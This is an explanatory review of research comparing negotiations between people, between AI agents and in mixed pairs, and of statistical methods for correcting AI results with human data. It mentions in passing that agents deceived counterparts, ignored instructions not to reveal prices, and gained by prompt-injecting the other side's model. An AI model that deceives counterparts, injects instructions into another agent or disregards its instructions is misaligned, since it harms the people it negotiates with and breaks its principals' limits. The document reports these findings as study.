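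Some newer evidence suggests the choice of model can matter more than the prompt. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), Claude agents traded books for the company's employees. The researchers then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. In the MIT tournament, every agent used the same model, so the prompts were the only lasting difference between agents. If the tournament had mixed strong and weak models, the effects of warmth and dominance might have been small in comparison.

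*PieArena* (2026), a benchmark with over 25,000 negotiations between AI agents on business-school cases, found that models differ in how much they deceive and in the reputation they earn. It would therefore be unwise to treat any one model as typical of AI negotiators, let alone of people. The tournament also found tactics that work only on AI agents, so an agent's success against other agents doesn't reliably predict its success against people.

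In December 2026, Yale University announced an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models, examining which model does best and why. According to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), the announcement names neither the models nor the winner. A ranking alone would reveal little about warmth or dominance, because the winner might be friendlier, firmer or just better at arithmetic. To isolate the effect of warmth, researchers would have to give all five models the same warm and cold instructions and check whether the effect had the same direction and size in each. If it varied widely, there would be little reason to expect people to match any particular model.

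## The same bargaining tasks played by humans, by AI agents and by mixed pairs

People and AI agents playing the same bargaining game can reach similar totals through quite different offers and refusals. Whether such a result counts as a similarity or a difference is partly a matter of emphasis. Vaccaro and Curhan cite one experiment with nearly equal totals as a sign of strong connections between human and AI negotiations, although its researchers stress how differently the two groups traded. They cite another as a sign of important differences, although it found that AI agents generally bargained like people. For warmth and dominance, the offers and refusals matter more than the totals, because a negotiator's manner can change the total only by changing what people offer and accept.

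### A trading game for three players

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reported the nearly equal totals. Each of three players starts with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has a private value between 10 cents and $1 for every other colour. If one player values blue chips at 20 cents and another at 90 cents, the first can sell blue chips to the second for green ones and both gain. Players cannot chat. They take turns proposing a trade, and the other two privately accept or decline. If both accept, the computer picks one at random to make the trade. The game ends after nine proposals.

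The researchers had 216 people in the United States play 144 games with chips in two, three or four colours. They gave the same starting chips and private values to groups of AI agents running on GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro, two models from May 2024. A third set of groups consisted of "Bayesian" agents, which run a program written for this game. After each acceptance or refusal, the program updates its estimate of the other players' values, then proposes the trade with the highest expected profit for itself. No group mixed people with AI.

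The table shows how much of the greatest possible total gain each kind of group captured.

| Players | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% |

Only GPT-4o matched people, but the estimate of the gap between them is imprecise. In the three-colour game, its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the paper's standard errors, runs from about 7 points in people's favour to 13 points in GPT-4o's.

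### Similar totals by different routes

The offers differed much more. These figures are averages from the three-colour game.

| Proposer | Proposer's gain per accepted trade | Chips offered per chip requested, accepted trades | Chips offered per chip requested, refused trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $1.21 | 1.04 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | $0.44 | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Bayesian agents | $3.17 | 0.94 | 0.78 |

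People tended to propose swapping equal numbers of chips, apparently because that looked fair. GPT-4o agents often offered more chips than they asked for, and other GPT-4o agents usually accepted. People asked for more than the agents did, and other people refused them more often. GPT-4o groups gained about as much in total as human groups, but their proposers kept so little that the rest of the gain must have gone to the agents who accepted, or come from extra trades.

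Qian and colleagues suggest that language models are so accommodating because their training rewards cooperative conversation. Poor arithmetic may also play a part. Both models sometimes proposed trades that would lose them money, although the prompt prohibited this. In the two-colour game, Gemini agents lost an average of 31 cents on the proposals that others accepted. If such offers come from miscalculation rather than generosity, a newer model might stop making them without becoming any less cooperative.

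A player who accepts offers readily can also lose out, because chips traded early may be needed for a better offer later. In one game, a player gained $1.80 by giving up nine red chips, then had too few left to take an offer worth $2.00 on the next turn. GPT-4o agents often ended up in this position.

Refusals don't always do much harm, though. The Bayesian agents proposed trades that favoured themselves and were often refused, but they still gained the most. A refusal in the chip game uses up one turn out of nine, whereas a refusal between a supplier and a retailer negotiating a single contract can end the whole relationship.

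Equal totals can hide these differences. Suppose a retailer makes one offer on each of ten box contracts, first with people on both sides and then with AI agents on both sides.

| | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Offers accepted, out of ten | 5 | 8 |
| Joint gain per deal | 12 points | 7.5 points |
| Total joint gain | 60 points | 60 points |

Half of the human negotiations failed, compared with a fifth of the AI ones, so a change of manner could rescue a much larger share of negotiations between people. The last row alone is therefore not enough to conclude that AI agents could stand in for people.

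### Human and AI moves in the same game

Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, came closest to covering all three pairings with one task. They used the chip game again, with 243 people in 81 groups, and gave players an AI assistant running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one version the assistant was a delegate, which made and answered offers without asking the player first. Players delegated about 49% of their offers and 26% of their responses, so the games mixed human and AI moves.

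Human-only groups captured 53.7% of the possible gain, simulated groups of AI agents 59.5%, and the groups with delegates about 62%. The human figure comes from earlier research by Qian and colleagues, which used the same recruitment, pay rates and interface.

These gaps are uncertain. The delegate groups' lead over the human-only groups has a p-value of 0.03, which rises to 0.10 after correcting for the three kinds of assistant tested. Zhu and colleagues call the AI groups' lead over people significant, but each of those two percentages has a margin of 2.4 points. If these margins are standard errors, the p-value is about 0.09.

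The result for the AI groups is still informative because it differs from that of Qian and colleagues, who had found that Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than people at this game. With more elaborate instructions, the same model did at least as well as people. A comparison between "AI" and "humans" therefore compares people with one model given one set of instructions.

The delegate games also give a rough check on whether AI offers are easy to accept. When most of the responders were people, about 45% of the delegate's offers led to a trade, compared with about 50% of the offers people made themselves (calculated from the paper's figures). The AI's offers may have had no advantage because people are choosier than AI agents, or because this delegate asked for more than GPT-4o did. Players also chose when to delegate, so the two sets of offers may have come at different points in the game.

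When the assistant could only advise, the groups did no better than people alone. Players who asked for a suggested offer changed it 29% of the time, and about half of those changes made the trade smaller. A company that lets its staff edit an AI agent's offers may therefore get results close to those of people bargaining alone.

Nobody in these games could see which moves came from the AI, so the results show how people respond to AI offers when they can't identify them as such. Godazgar and colleagues found that knowing an opponent is an AI can matter by itself.

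### Suppliers and retailers

Two other studies used a task closer to the box contract. In that task, a supplier and a retailer negotiate the wholesale price and the order size before anyone knows how much customers will buy.

In *Talking terms*, a 2026 paper in *Decision Sciences*, Kirshner, Pan and Wu had AI agents play both supplier and retailer. *AI exhibits human-like bargaining behavior* (Kirshner, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the design as eight groups, each with three suppliers and three retailers. The human benchmark came from an experiment that Davis and Hyndman published in 2021. The comparison covered the agreed price, the quantity, the supplier's share of the profit, and efficiency, which is the share of the possible joint profit that the two sides achieve.

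The agents used simple rules of thumb and generally bargained as people do, but they were more inclined to reach a deal. This made them more efficient overall, though it may also have made the division of profit less equal. When production costs were high, for example, AI suppliers tended to accept less profitable agreements. If paper prices rose, a box supplier's agent might accept a margin that a human manager would refuse.

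In another experiment, the researchers misled agents into believing that their costs were higher than they were. This improved the supplier's result but worsened the retailer's and reduced overall efficiency. A supplier could therefore make its agent hold out for more without changing the agent's tone. An experiment that measured dominance only by the wording of messages would not detect this.

The comparison's main weakness is that the humans and the agents took part in different experiments, years apart. People in a laboratory also get tired and watch the clock, and programs don't, so the researchers had to decide how negotiations between agents would end. And 48 agents are not equivalent to 48 people, because agents that share a model and instructions are more like one negotiator playing many times. Adding more of them would reveal little about how a different model would behave.

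In *Haggling with a bot* (2026), Chen and Huang paired human retailers with AI suppliers. According to Fu and colleagues, the outcomes in most conditions resembled benchmarks from earlier research on negotiations between people. The exception was when the retailer bore the inventory risk and the two sides could exchange only structured offers. The AI suppliers then obtained higher wholesale prices and a larger share of the gains.

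Inventory risk means the retailer pays for whatever it can't sell. If it orders 10,000 Christmas boxes at 92 cents and sells 8,000, it has paid $1,840 for unsold boxes. A retailer that bears this risk needs a lower price to make the order worthwhile. It can explain this in conversation, but when the two sides exchange only numbers, it can only make a lower offer, which may look like ordinary haggling.

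That could be why the AI's advantage appeared only without free conversation. Or language models may bargain harder when they exchange numbers and become more accommodating when they chat. Either explanation would be relevant here, since a bargainer needs some channel to convey warmth. But the advantage was one exception among several conditions, it was measured against people in other experiments, and Fu and colleagues' summary does not give its size. It could reflect chance or differences between the participants.

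### How often AI agents refuse

Kirshner and colleagues say their agents settle readily because of a "myopic view that any agreement is better than no agreement". That view is correct when an offer is final and profitable, at least for a negotiator who cares only about money. People turn down profitable offers because they find them unfair or hope for better ones. Agreeing readily hurts an agent only when refusing would have brought a better offer, or when the other side learns that the agent never refuses.

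Other research finds that AI agents rarely fail to agree. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew the likely demand negotiated a quantity and a payment with a seller who did not. The agents agreed 98.9% of the time. The study had no human players. It compared the agents with a mathematical model of rational bargainers, who would agree within two rounds whenever a deal could benefit both, so the high agreement rate is not a flaw by that standard. *TERMS Bench*, which tested 13 agents in price negotiations, likewise found that the leading models reached about as many deals as possible but differed in how much they gained from them.

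If AI agents almost never refuse, warmth can prevent few impasses. At an agreement rate of 98.9%, a friendlier manner could add at most 1.1 deals per 100. In the invented contracts, suppose that warmth persuades half of the negotiators who would otherwise refuse. Between people, the expected total rises from 60 points to 90. Between AI agents, it rises only to 67.5, even though warmth is equally likely to reverse each refusal.

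AI agents also resist dominance less, for the same reason. Suppose the retailer splits each deal evenly and earns 30 points in total from either kind of supplier, with 6 points from each of five willing humans or 3.75 from each of eight willing AI agents. It then presses for two more points per deal. If two of the human suppliers take offence and refuse, the retailer earns 8 points from each of the other three, or 24 in total. If all eight AI suppliers accept, it earns 5.75 points from each, or 46 in total. A researcher who tested the tactic only on AI agents would recommend it, even though it reduces the retailer's earnings with people.

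This argument depends on why AI agents agree so often. They might accept almost anything, in which case pressure would work, or they might seldom receive an offer worth refusing because other AI agents are so accommodating. In the chip game, the offers that GPT-4o agents refused were much stingier on average than those they accepted, which suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right. AI agents could therefore still refuse a dominant agent that made stingy offers. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the same set of offers to people and to AI agents.

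AI agents do not always reach agreement either. In the MIT competition, where agents were told they could walk away, a typical agent closed only about 63% of its rental contracts. Those instructions and the competitors' own prompts probably explain much of the contrast with Liang and Xu's 98.9%, although the tasks and models also differed. How much researchers encourage agents to refuse may therefore affect whether warmth appears to prevent impasses between them.

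Buyers may also have less need of warmth to get information from AI agents. In *LLM Rationalis?*, sellers running on three of OpenAI's smaller models often revealed the lowest price they would accept, despite instructions not to. A friendly buyer can't gain much by winning the trust of a seller that has already revealed that price.

In that study, active listening and empathetic questions, which are close to warmth, made up 30% of the tactics humans used and under 5% of those used by each model. An experiment comparing "warm" agents with ordinary ones would therefore start from a colder baseline than the same experiment with people, and the added warmth might have a larger effect for that reason alone.

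### Which pairings the studies cover

The table shows which pairings each study observed and where its human-human results came from.

| Study | Human-human | Human-AI | AI-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | Same study | No | Yes |
| Zhu and colleagues | Earlier study | People with an optional, hidden AI delegate | Yes, simulated |
| Kirshner and colleagues | Earlier study | No | Yes |
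| Chen and Huang | Earlier studies | Yes | No |
| Fu and colleagues | Same study | Yes | No |
| Liang and Xu | No | No | Yes |

None of these studies varied the negotiators' warmth or dominance. Others have varied similar traits within a single pairing. The MIT competition did so between AI agents, and *Brave new procurement deals* (Herold, Heller and colleagues, 2025) had human suppliers negotiate with either a competitive or a collaborative chatbot. No study appears to have varied both warmth and dominance across all three pairings. Combining results from separate studies is a poor substitute, because the task and instructions can change the outcome as much as the pairing does.

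## When AI-AI findings can be applied to people

AI-AI negotiations can help researchers choose what to test on people, and they can make a study of people somewhat more precise. They can't show on their own how people respond to warmth or dominance, because running more of them doesn't measure how AI agents differ from people.

### Mapping the effects of warmth and dominance

Vaccaro and Curhan call their proposal "personality engineering". Researchers set an AI agent's warmth and dominance to chosen levels, such as 50 out of 100 for each, and vary whether it faces a person or another AI agent. They run many AI-AI negotiations to measure how the results change across all combinations of warmth and dominance. They then run fewer human-AI and human-human negotiations to find where the AI-AI results don't hold for people.

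Vaccaro and Curhan list four advantages of AI agents over human negotiators in such research: precision, repertoire, consistency and scalability. People told to be "somewhat warm and somewhat dominant" interpret the instruction differently, whereas researchers can adjust an agent in small steps and check the result with questionnaires, human ratings and analyses of its messages. An agent can be very warm and very dominant at once, which few people can sustain. It can also stay warm towards a hostile counterpart and start its next negotiation unaffected by the last one. Researchers can run thousands of negotiations in parallel. Eleven levels each of warmth and dominance make 121 personas, so testing each persona in 100 negotiations would take 12,100 negotiations.

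Researchers would keep the advantages of precision, repertoire and consistency if the agent whose manner they are studying negotiated with a person, because all three come from that agent. Only scale depends on the counterpart also being an AI. An AI counterpart saves time and money, but it replaces the person whose response the researchers want to know about.

Vaccaro and Curhan acknowledge limits to the proposal. An agent that behaves in a friendly way need not have a stable disposition like a person's. Raising its warmth from 60 to 70 may change its behaviour more, or less, than raising it from 70 to 80. The results may depend on the underlying model, so researchers need to replicate them with other models and prompts. Nobody knows whether people would find a very warm and very dominant agent skilled or unnatural.

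### Shifts, changes of size and reversals

Whether advice from the map works on people depends on how an agent's results with people differ from its results with other AI agents. The invented figures below show an agent's average points with AI counterparts and three possible patterns with people.

| Agent's manner | AI counterparts | People: constant shift | People: change of size | People: change of sign |
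|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 50 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Neutral | 60 | 50 | 44 | 45 |
| Warm | 70 | 60 | 48 | 40 |

A constant shift is harmless for most purposes. The agent earns 10 points less with people whatever its manner, so the ranking of the three personas and the 20-point gain from warmth stay the same. Kirshner and colleagues found that AI agents are more inclined than people to reach a deal. This could be a constant shift, but they did not test whether it was the same for every persona. The shift can't be constant where AI agents already agree almost every time, because there are almost no refusals left for a friendlier manner to prevent.

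In *LLM Rationalis?*, people settled near $230,000, the midpoint of the range both sides could accept, while two of OpenAI's smaller models drifted to $225,000, the seller's minimum, whichever side they played. Researchers could still use AI agents to compare personas if this $5,000 gap were the same for every persona, but it may not be. If a model ends up at the seller's minimum regardless of what the other side says, it will show no effect of warmth on price, even if people would respond to warmth.

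When an effect differs only in size between AI agents and people, AI-AI findings can still be used to predict its direction in people. In the punishment game described earlier, for instance, asking for a report of emotions increased punishment among both people and AI agents, but the increase was larger in three of the four models than in people. If the effect of warmth also differed only in size, a company could rely on an AI-AI finding that warmth helps, but not on the estimate of how much.

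If a persona has both benefits and drawbacks, advice from AI-AI findings can be wrong for people even when the persona's effects differ only in size. In the MIT competition, warmer agents closed more rental contracts on slightly worse terms. Suppose that with people, warmth lowered the value of each deal by the same amount but won only two extra deals per 100 negotiations instead of about 12. The warm agent would then average about 1,891 points, compared with 1,905 for the typical agent, so warmth would no longer be an advantage overall.

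Advice based on AI-AI findings fails outright when the effect runs in the opposite direction in people. For example, GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more, while people punished less. In negotiation, the most likely reversal involves warmth when only the price is at stake. Warmth cost human buyers money in the sugar-bowl experiment, whereas warm AI agents earned more on average in the MIT competition. Much of this contrast disappears if researchers exclude negotiations that ended without a deal, so that choice can determine whether the AI-AI data agree with research on people or contradict it.

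### Two kinds of human negotiation

A company that deploys a purchasing agent wants to know about human-AI negotiations, while a psychologist testing a theory of bargaining may care only about human-human ones. An AI-AI finding may apply to one and not the other. Write each pairing for the effect of warmth in that pairing, with the warm side sending the same messages throughout. Then

human-human − AI-AI = (human-human − human-AI) + (human-AI − AI-AI)

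The bracket containing "human-human" is the difference in signal effects, or how much more strongly people respond to warmth from a person than to warmth from an AI. The other bracket is how much more strongly a person responds to an AI agent's warmth than another AI does.

These two differences can cancel out. Suppose warmth raises the agreement rate by 12 percentage points between people, by 12 between AI agents, and by only 5 when an AI is warm to a person. The differences are then 7 and −7. Researchers who compared their AI-AI result with negotiations between people would find the same effect, but a company relying on that result would expect more than twice the gain its agent would get with people.

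The 2013 experiment with animated faces suggests that such a gap is possible, because anger gained far more when participants believed they were dealing with a human than when they believed they were dealing with a computer. If AI counterparts responded as people did to the supposed human, researchers relying on them would misjudge how people respond to a computer.

Some AI-AI findings don't apply to people, whether they negotiate with AI agents or with each other. For example, Vaccaro and colleagues found that some agents gained from prompt injection (inserting instructions for the other side's model into the conversation), but people aren't vulnerable to this.

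### Correcting AI results with human ones

Vaccaro and Curhan recommend treating AI-AI results as informative about people but not interchangeable with results from people. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, developed a method for this. It treats human results as the gold standard and uses a larger set of AI results to make the estimate more precise. The calculation comes from a technique called prediction-powered inference:

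estimate = human mean + λ × (mean of many AI results − mean of AI results matched to the human cases)

Suppose 100 human suppliers negotiate with a warm purchasing agent and concede 20 points on average. Researchers also have an AI play each supplier in a separate negotiation, with the same background and instructions. These matched AI suppliers concede 26 points on average. Another 10,000 AI suppliers, drawn from the same range of backgrounds, concede 28. If λ is 0.5, the estimate for people is 20 + 0.5 × (28 − 26) = 21 points.

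The 100 matched AI suppliers conceded two points less than AI suppliers in general. This suggests that the human sample happened to include more tough cases than usual, so the correction raises the estimate slightly. The AI suppliers' general tendency to concede more than people doesn't affect the correction. If they all conceded ten points more, both AI means would rise by ten and the difference would still be two.

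The number λ sets how much weight the AI results get. In Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, a λ of 0 ignores the AI results, a λ of 1 gives the original form of prediction-powered inference, and the method chooses whichever value makes the estimate most precise. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance for any λ. With n human cases and N further AI cases, it is

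σ²/n + λ²τ²(1/n + 1/N) − 2λρστ/n

Here σ and τ are the standard deviations of the human and AI results, and ρ is the correlation between human results and their matched AI results. The variance is smallest when λ = ρσ / [τ(1 + n/N)]. Substituting that value gives

variance = (σ²/n) × [1 − ρ²N/(N + n)]

With unlimited AI data, N/(N + n) is 1. A correlation of 0.5 then multiplies the variance by 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so 100 human cases give the same precision as 100/0.75, or about 133, would without AI data. The table gives the equivalent of 100 human cases in other situations.

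| Correlation (ρ) | 100 further AI cases | 1,000 further AI cases | Unlimited AI cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 105 | 109 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 114 | 129 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 132 | 180 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 168 | 379 | 526 |

At low correlations, going beyond 1,000 AI cases adds almost nothing. Predicting each person's behavior more accurately helps much more than running another million AI negotiations.

Results so far are at the low end of the table. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports that Broska's team added 100,000 AI predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas. The combined data were equivalent to at most 11,275 human decisions, which implies a correlation of about 0.35. Another team, using social surveys and 100 human responses, gained up to 14%. Neither study involved negotiation. The 0.54 correlation between human and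 AI ratings in the MIT competition can't be used as ρ, because ρ has to relate what people do to what an AI does in their place.

Researchers using this method also still have to recruit people. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) gives a simulated example with a budget of $5,000, in which each person costs $5 and each AI prediction costs one cent. The best plan recruits 970 people, only 30 fewer than if the whole budget went to recruitment. Adding the AI predictions makes those 970 people as informative as about 1,900 would be without them, but the simulated predictions were much more accurate than those for the moral dilemmas.

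### What the AI has to predict

The effect of warmth is the difference between a group that meets a warm agent and a group that meets a cold one. Chen and colleagues show that the variance of such a difference is the sum of the two groups' variances, each reduced according to the correlation (ρ) between AI and human results within that group. The AI results therefore help only if the AI can predict which suppliers will concede more than others to the same agent. If it predicts only that suppliers in general concede more to a warm agent, ρ is zero in both groups and the AI results don't reduce the variance.

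The method can correct the result for one of the map's 121 personas only if researchers have data from people who faced that persona. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to regression slopes, so researchers could instead give each person a randomly chosen persona and estimate the average effect of an extra point of warmth. That would correct the map's overall slope, but it could leave peaks or dips that exist only among AI agents.

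With few human cases, AI data can make an estimate worse, because the best λ depends on ρ, which researchers have to estimate from those same cases. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show that only large samples guarantee what Angelopoulos and colleagues claimed, that their intervals "always improve" on those from human data alone. If results follow a bell curve, ρ must exceed 1/√(n − 2) for the AI data to help, which is 0.24 with 20 human cases and 0.10 with 100. At a correlation of 0.2, AI data would therefore reduce precision in a study of 20 people and improve it slightly in a study of 100.

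### Matching a conversation

Van Loon and Kanopka's method doesn't require accurate AI results, but it does require that the human and AI-only cases come from the same population, that researchers assign the treatment at random in both, and that they generate the AI predictions without using the human results. If the 100 human suppliers were experienced managers and the 10,000 AI suppliers were given instructions describing students, the gap between the AI means would partly reflect that difference, and the correction would introduce an error.

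Matching an AI to a person is fairly simple in a survey, where the AI gets the same question as the respondent, along with the respondent's age, education and so on, and gives one answer. Matching is harder in a negotiation because each message depends on the ones before it. If a human supplier replies to the first offer with a joke and the matched AI supplier replies with a number, the purchasing agent will answer them differently, and by the fifth message the two conversations may have little in common.

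Researchers can still match the starting conditions: the agent's persona, the role, the private information and the person's background. Matching this way is valid, but chance events during the conversation will lower the correlation. Researchers could reduce this effect by running each matched AI conversation several times and averaging the results, as long as they did the same for the large AI-only set. If half of the variation in AI results came from chance, enough repetition would raise a correlation of 0.35 to about 0.5.

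The method needs the same kind of prediction for the human cases and the AI-only cases. If researchers sought a higher correlation by showing the AI the first half of each human conversation and asking it to predict the outcome, they would also need thousands of half-finished human conversations for the AI-only cases. The first halves of AI-AI negotiations couldn't replace these, because they come from a different population.

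Human-human negotiations are harder still. Each pair counts as one case, so 200 people provide only 100 cases, and an AI has to stand in for both people. In human-AI negotiations, researchers can use the same AI agent throughout and replace only the person. The method is therefore easier to apply to how people respond to AI agents than to how they respond to each other.

Qian and colleagues found that quite different offers led to similar totals, so correcting one result, such as the total, doesn't correct the behaviour that produced it. Researchers who want to know how warmth changes offers, refusals or disclosure therefore have to collect human data on each.

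### The case against using AI as a stand-in

Hullman and colleagues object to the common practice of showing that an AI matches people on some tasks and then using it in place of people on related ones. An AI can be right on average and still give a wrong estimate of an effect. Suppose AI suppliers concede two points more than people would to a warm agent and two points less to a cold one. Their average error is zero, but the estimated effect of warmth is four points too large. In a simulation that Hullman and colleagues cite, even AI labels that were 90% accurate produced estimates that were biased by about 30%, with 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

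A model's training data may also include the experiments it is supposed to predict. If the data included descriptions of the angry phone buyer, the model might reproduce the published result in that task and fail in a new one. Hullman and colleagues note that in a review of 53 studies comparing AI with human participants, only one tested the AI on new scenarios.

AI results predict the direction of an effect in people better than its size. In a replication of 156 psychology and management experiments, language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but tended to exaggerate them. They also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. In a smaller set of simulations, which included bargaining over a mug, the models got the sign right for 10 of 12 effects and wrong for two of the smaller ones. Errors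 on small effects are a particular concern here because an AI's warmth may change people's concessions only slightly.

Most of this evidence comes from models asked to answer as a person would. Agents in AI-AI negotiations are usually told to get a good deal, so there is even less reason to expect them to behave like people. Researchers who want to learn about people should probably tell the AI counterpart to imitate a particular kind of supplier, including that supplier's mistakes and grudges, and then measure how closely it imitates one.

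Vaccaro and Curhan cite this critique and accept that AI and human data aren't interchangeable, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about how useful AI-AI findings are before anyone has corrected them. Hullman and colleagues think using AI to choose which experiments to run is less risky, but they warn that AI rankings are less precise than they look. For example, a ranking of 121 personas might only separate the good ones from the bad ones.

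Researchers could therefore use the map to pick a handful of personas to test on people, but the best persona for people might not be among them. For instance, pushy agents would do best against AI suppliers that rarely refuse, and researchers would then spend their budget for human testing on comparing several kinds of pushiness. Adding a few personas based on research with people, such as a warm and firm one, would reduce this risk at little expense.

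Hullman and colleagues also question whether correction is worthwhile, since the human data needed to estimate the AI's errors may be enough to answer the research question without the correction. This seems right for a simple question, such as whether a warm agent does better with people than a cold one. It is less clearly right for measuring the difference between responses to a human and to an AI, which takes far more people.

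### How many people the direct comparison needs

The direct test is the two-by-two experiment described at the start, which varies warmth and the supposed sender independently. Suppose warmth from a human raises concessions by 0.4 standard deviations and the same warmth from an AI raises them by 0.2. An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level if the true effect is about 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 to reach significance, plus 0.84 to do so 80% of the time).

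Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, gives the standard errors. If N people are split equally between a warm and a cold sender, the standard error of the effect is 2/√N standard deviations. If they are split among four groups, the standard error of the difference between the two effects is 4/√N. So researchers need

- for the effect of a human's warmth: 0.4 = 2.8 × 2/√N, so √N = 14 and N = 196
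- for the difference between human and AI: 0.2 = 2.8 × 4/√N, so √N = 56 and N = 3,136

The second experiment needs 16 times as many people, because the difference is half as large as the original effect and its standard error is twice as large with the same number of people. That multiple depends heavily on how much weaker the effect is with an AI.

| Effect of an AI's warmth (human's = 0.4) | Difference to detect | People needed |
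|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 784 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1,394 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 3,136 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 12,544 |

Even if people ignored an AI's warmth completely, the experiment would need about 200 people in each of four groups, compared with about 100 in each of two groups to detect the original effect. This matches a rule derived on Data Colada, a blog about research methods, that testing whether an effect disappears takes at least twice as many people per group as detecting the effect.

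With only 196 people, the four-group experiment would have about a 10% chance of detecting that the effect halves. Gelman calculates that statistically significant results from such an experiment would, on average, exaggerate the true difference more than threefold. So when a small study reports a dramatic gap between responses to humans and to AI, the true gap could easily be modest.

AI data would reduce these numbers somewhat. If an AI predicted people's concessions equally well in all four groups, with a correlation of 0.35, unlimited AI runs would cut the required sample from 3,136 people to about 2,750. A correlation of 0.5 would cut it to about 2,350. That reduction is useful when each person has to complete a whole negotiation, but the experiment would still be larger than most that have compared human and AI counterparts.

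Having each person meet all four kinds of counterpart could reduce the required sample far more. If people's responses to different counterparts correlate at 0.5, because some people concede more than others to everyone, about 390 people would be enough. The 2018 prisoner's dilemma experiment with supposed humans and computers used this approach and found an interaction in a sample of 281 people. But a negotiation takes longer than a single choice, and someone who has just dealt with a cold human may find the next counterpart warmer than they otherwise would. Researchers could randomize the order and check whether first negotiations show the same pattern, but with 390 people that check would be too imprecise to rule out a moderate distortion.
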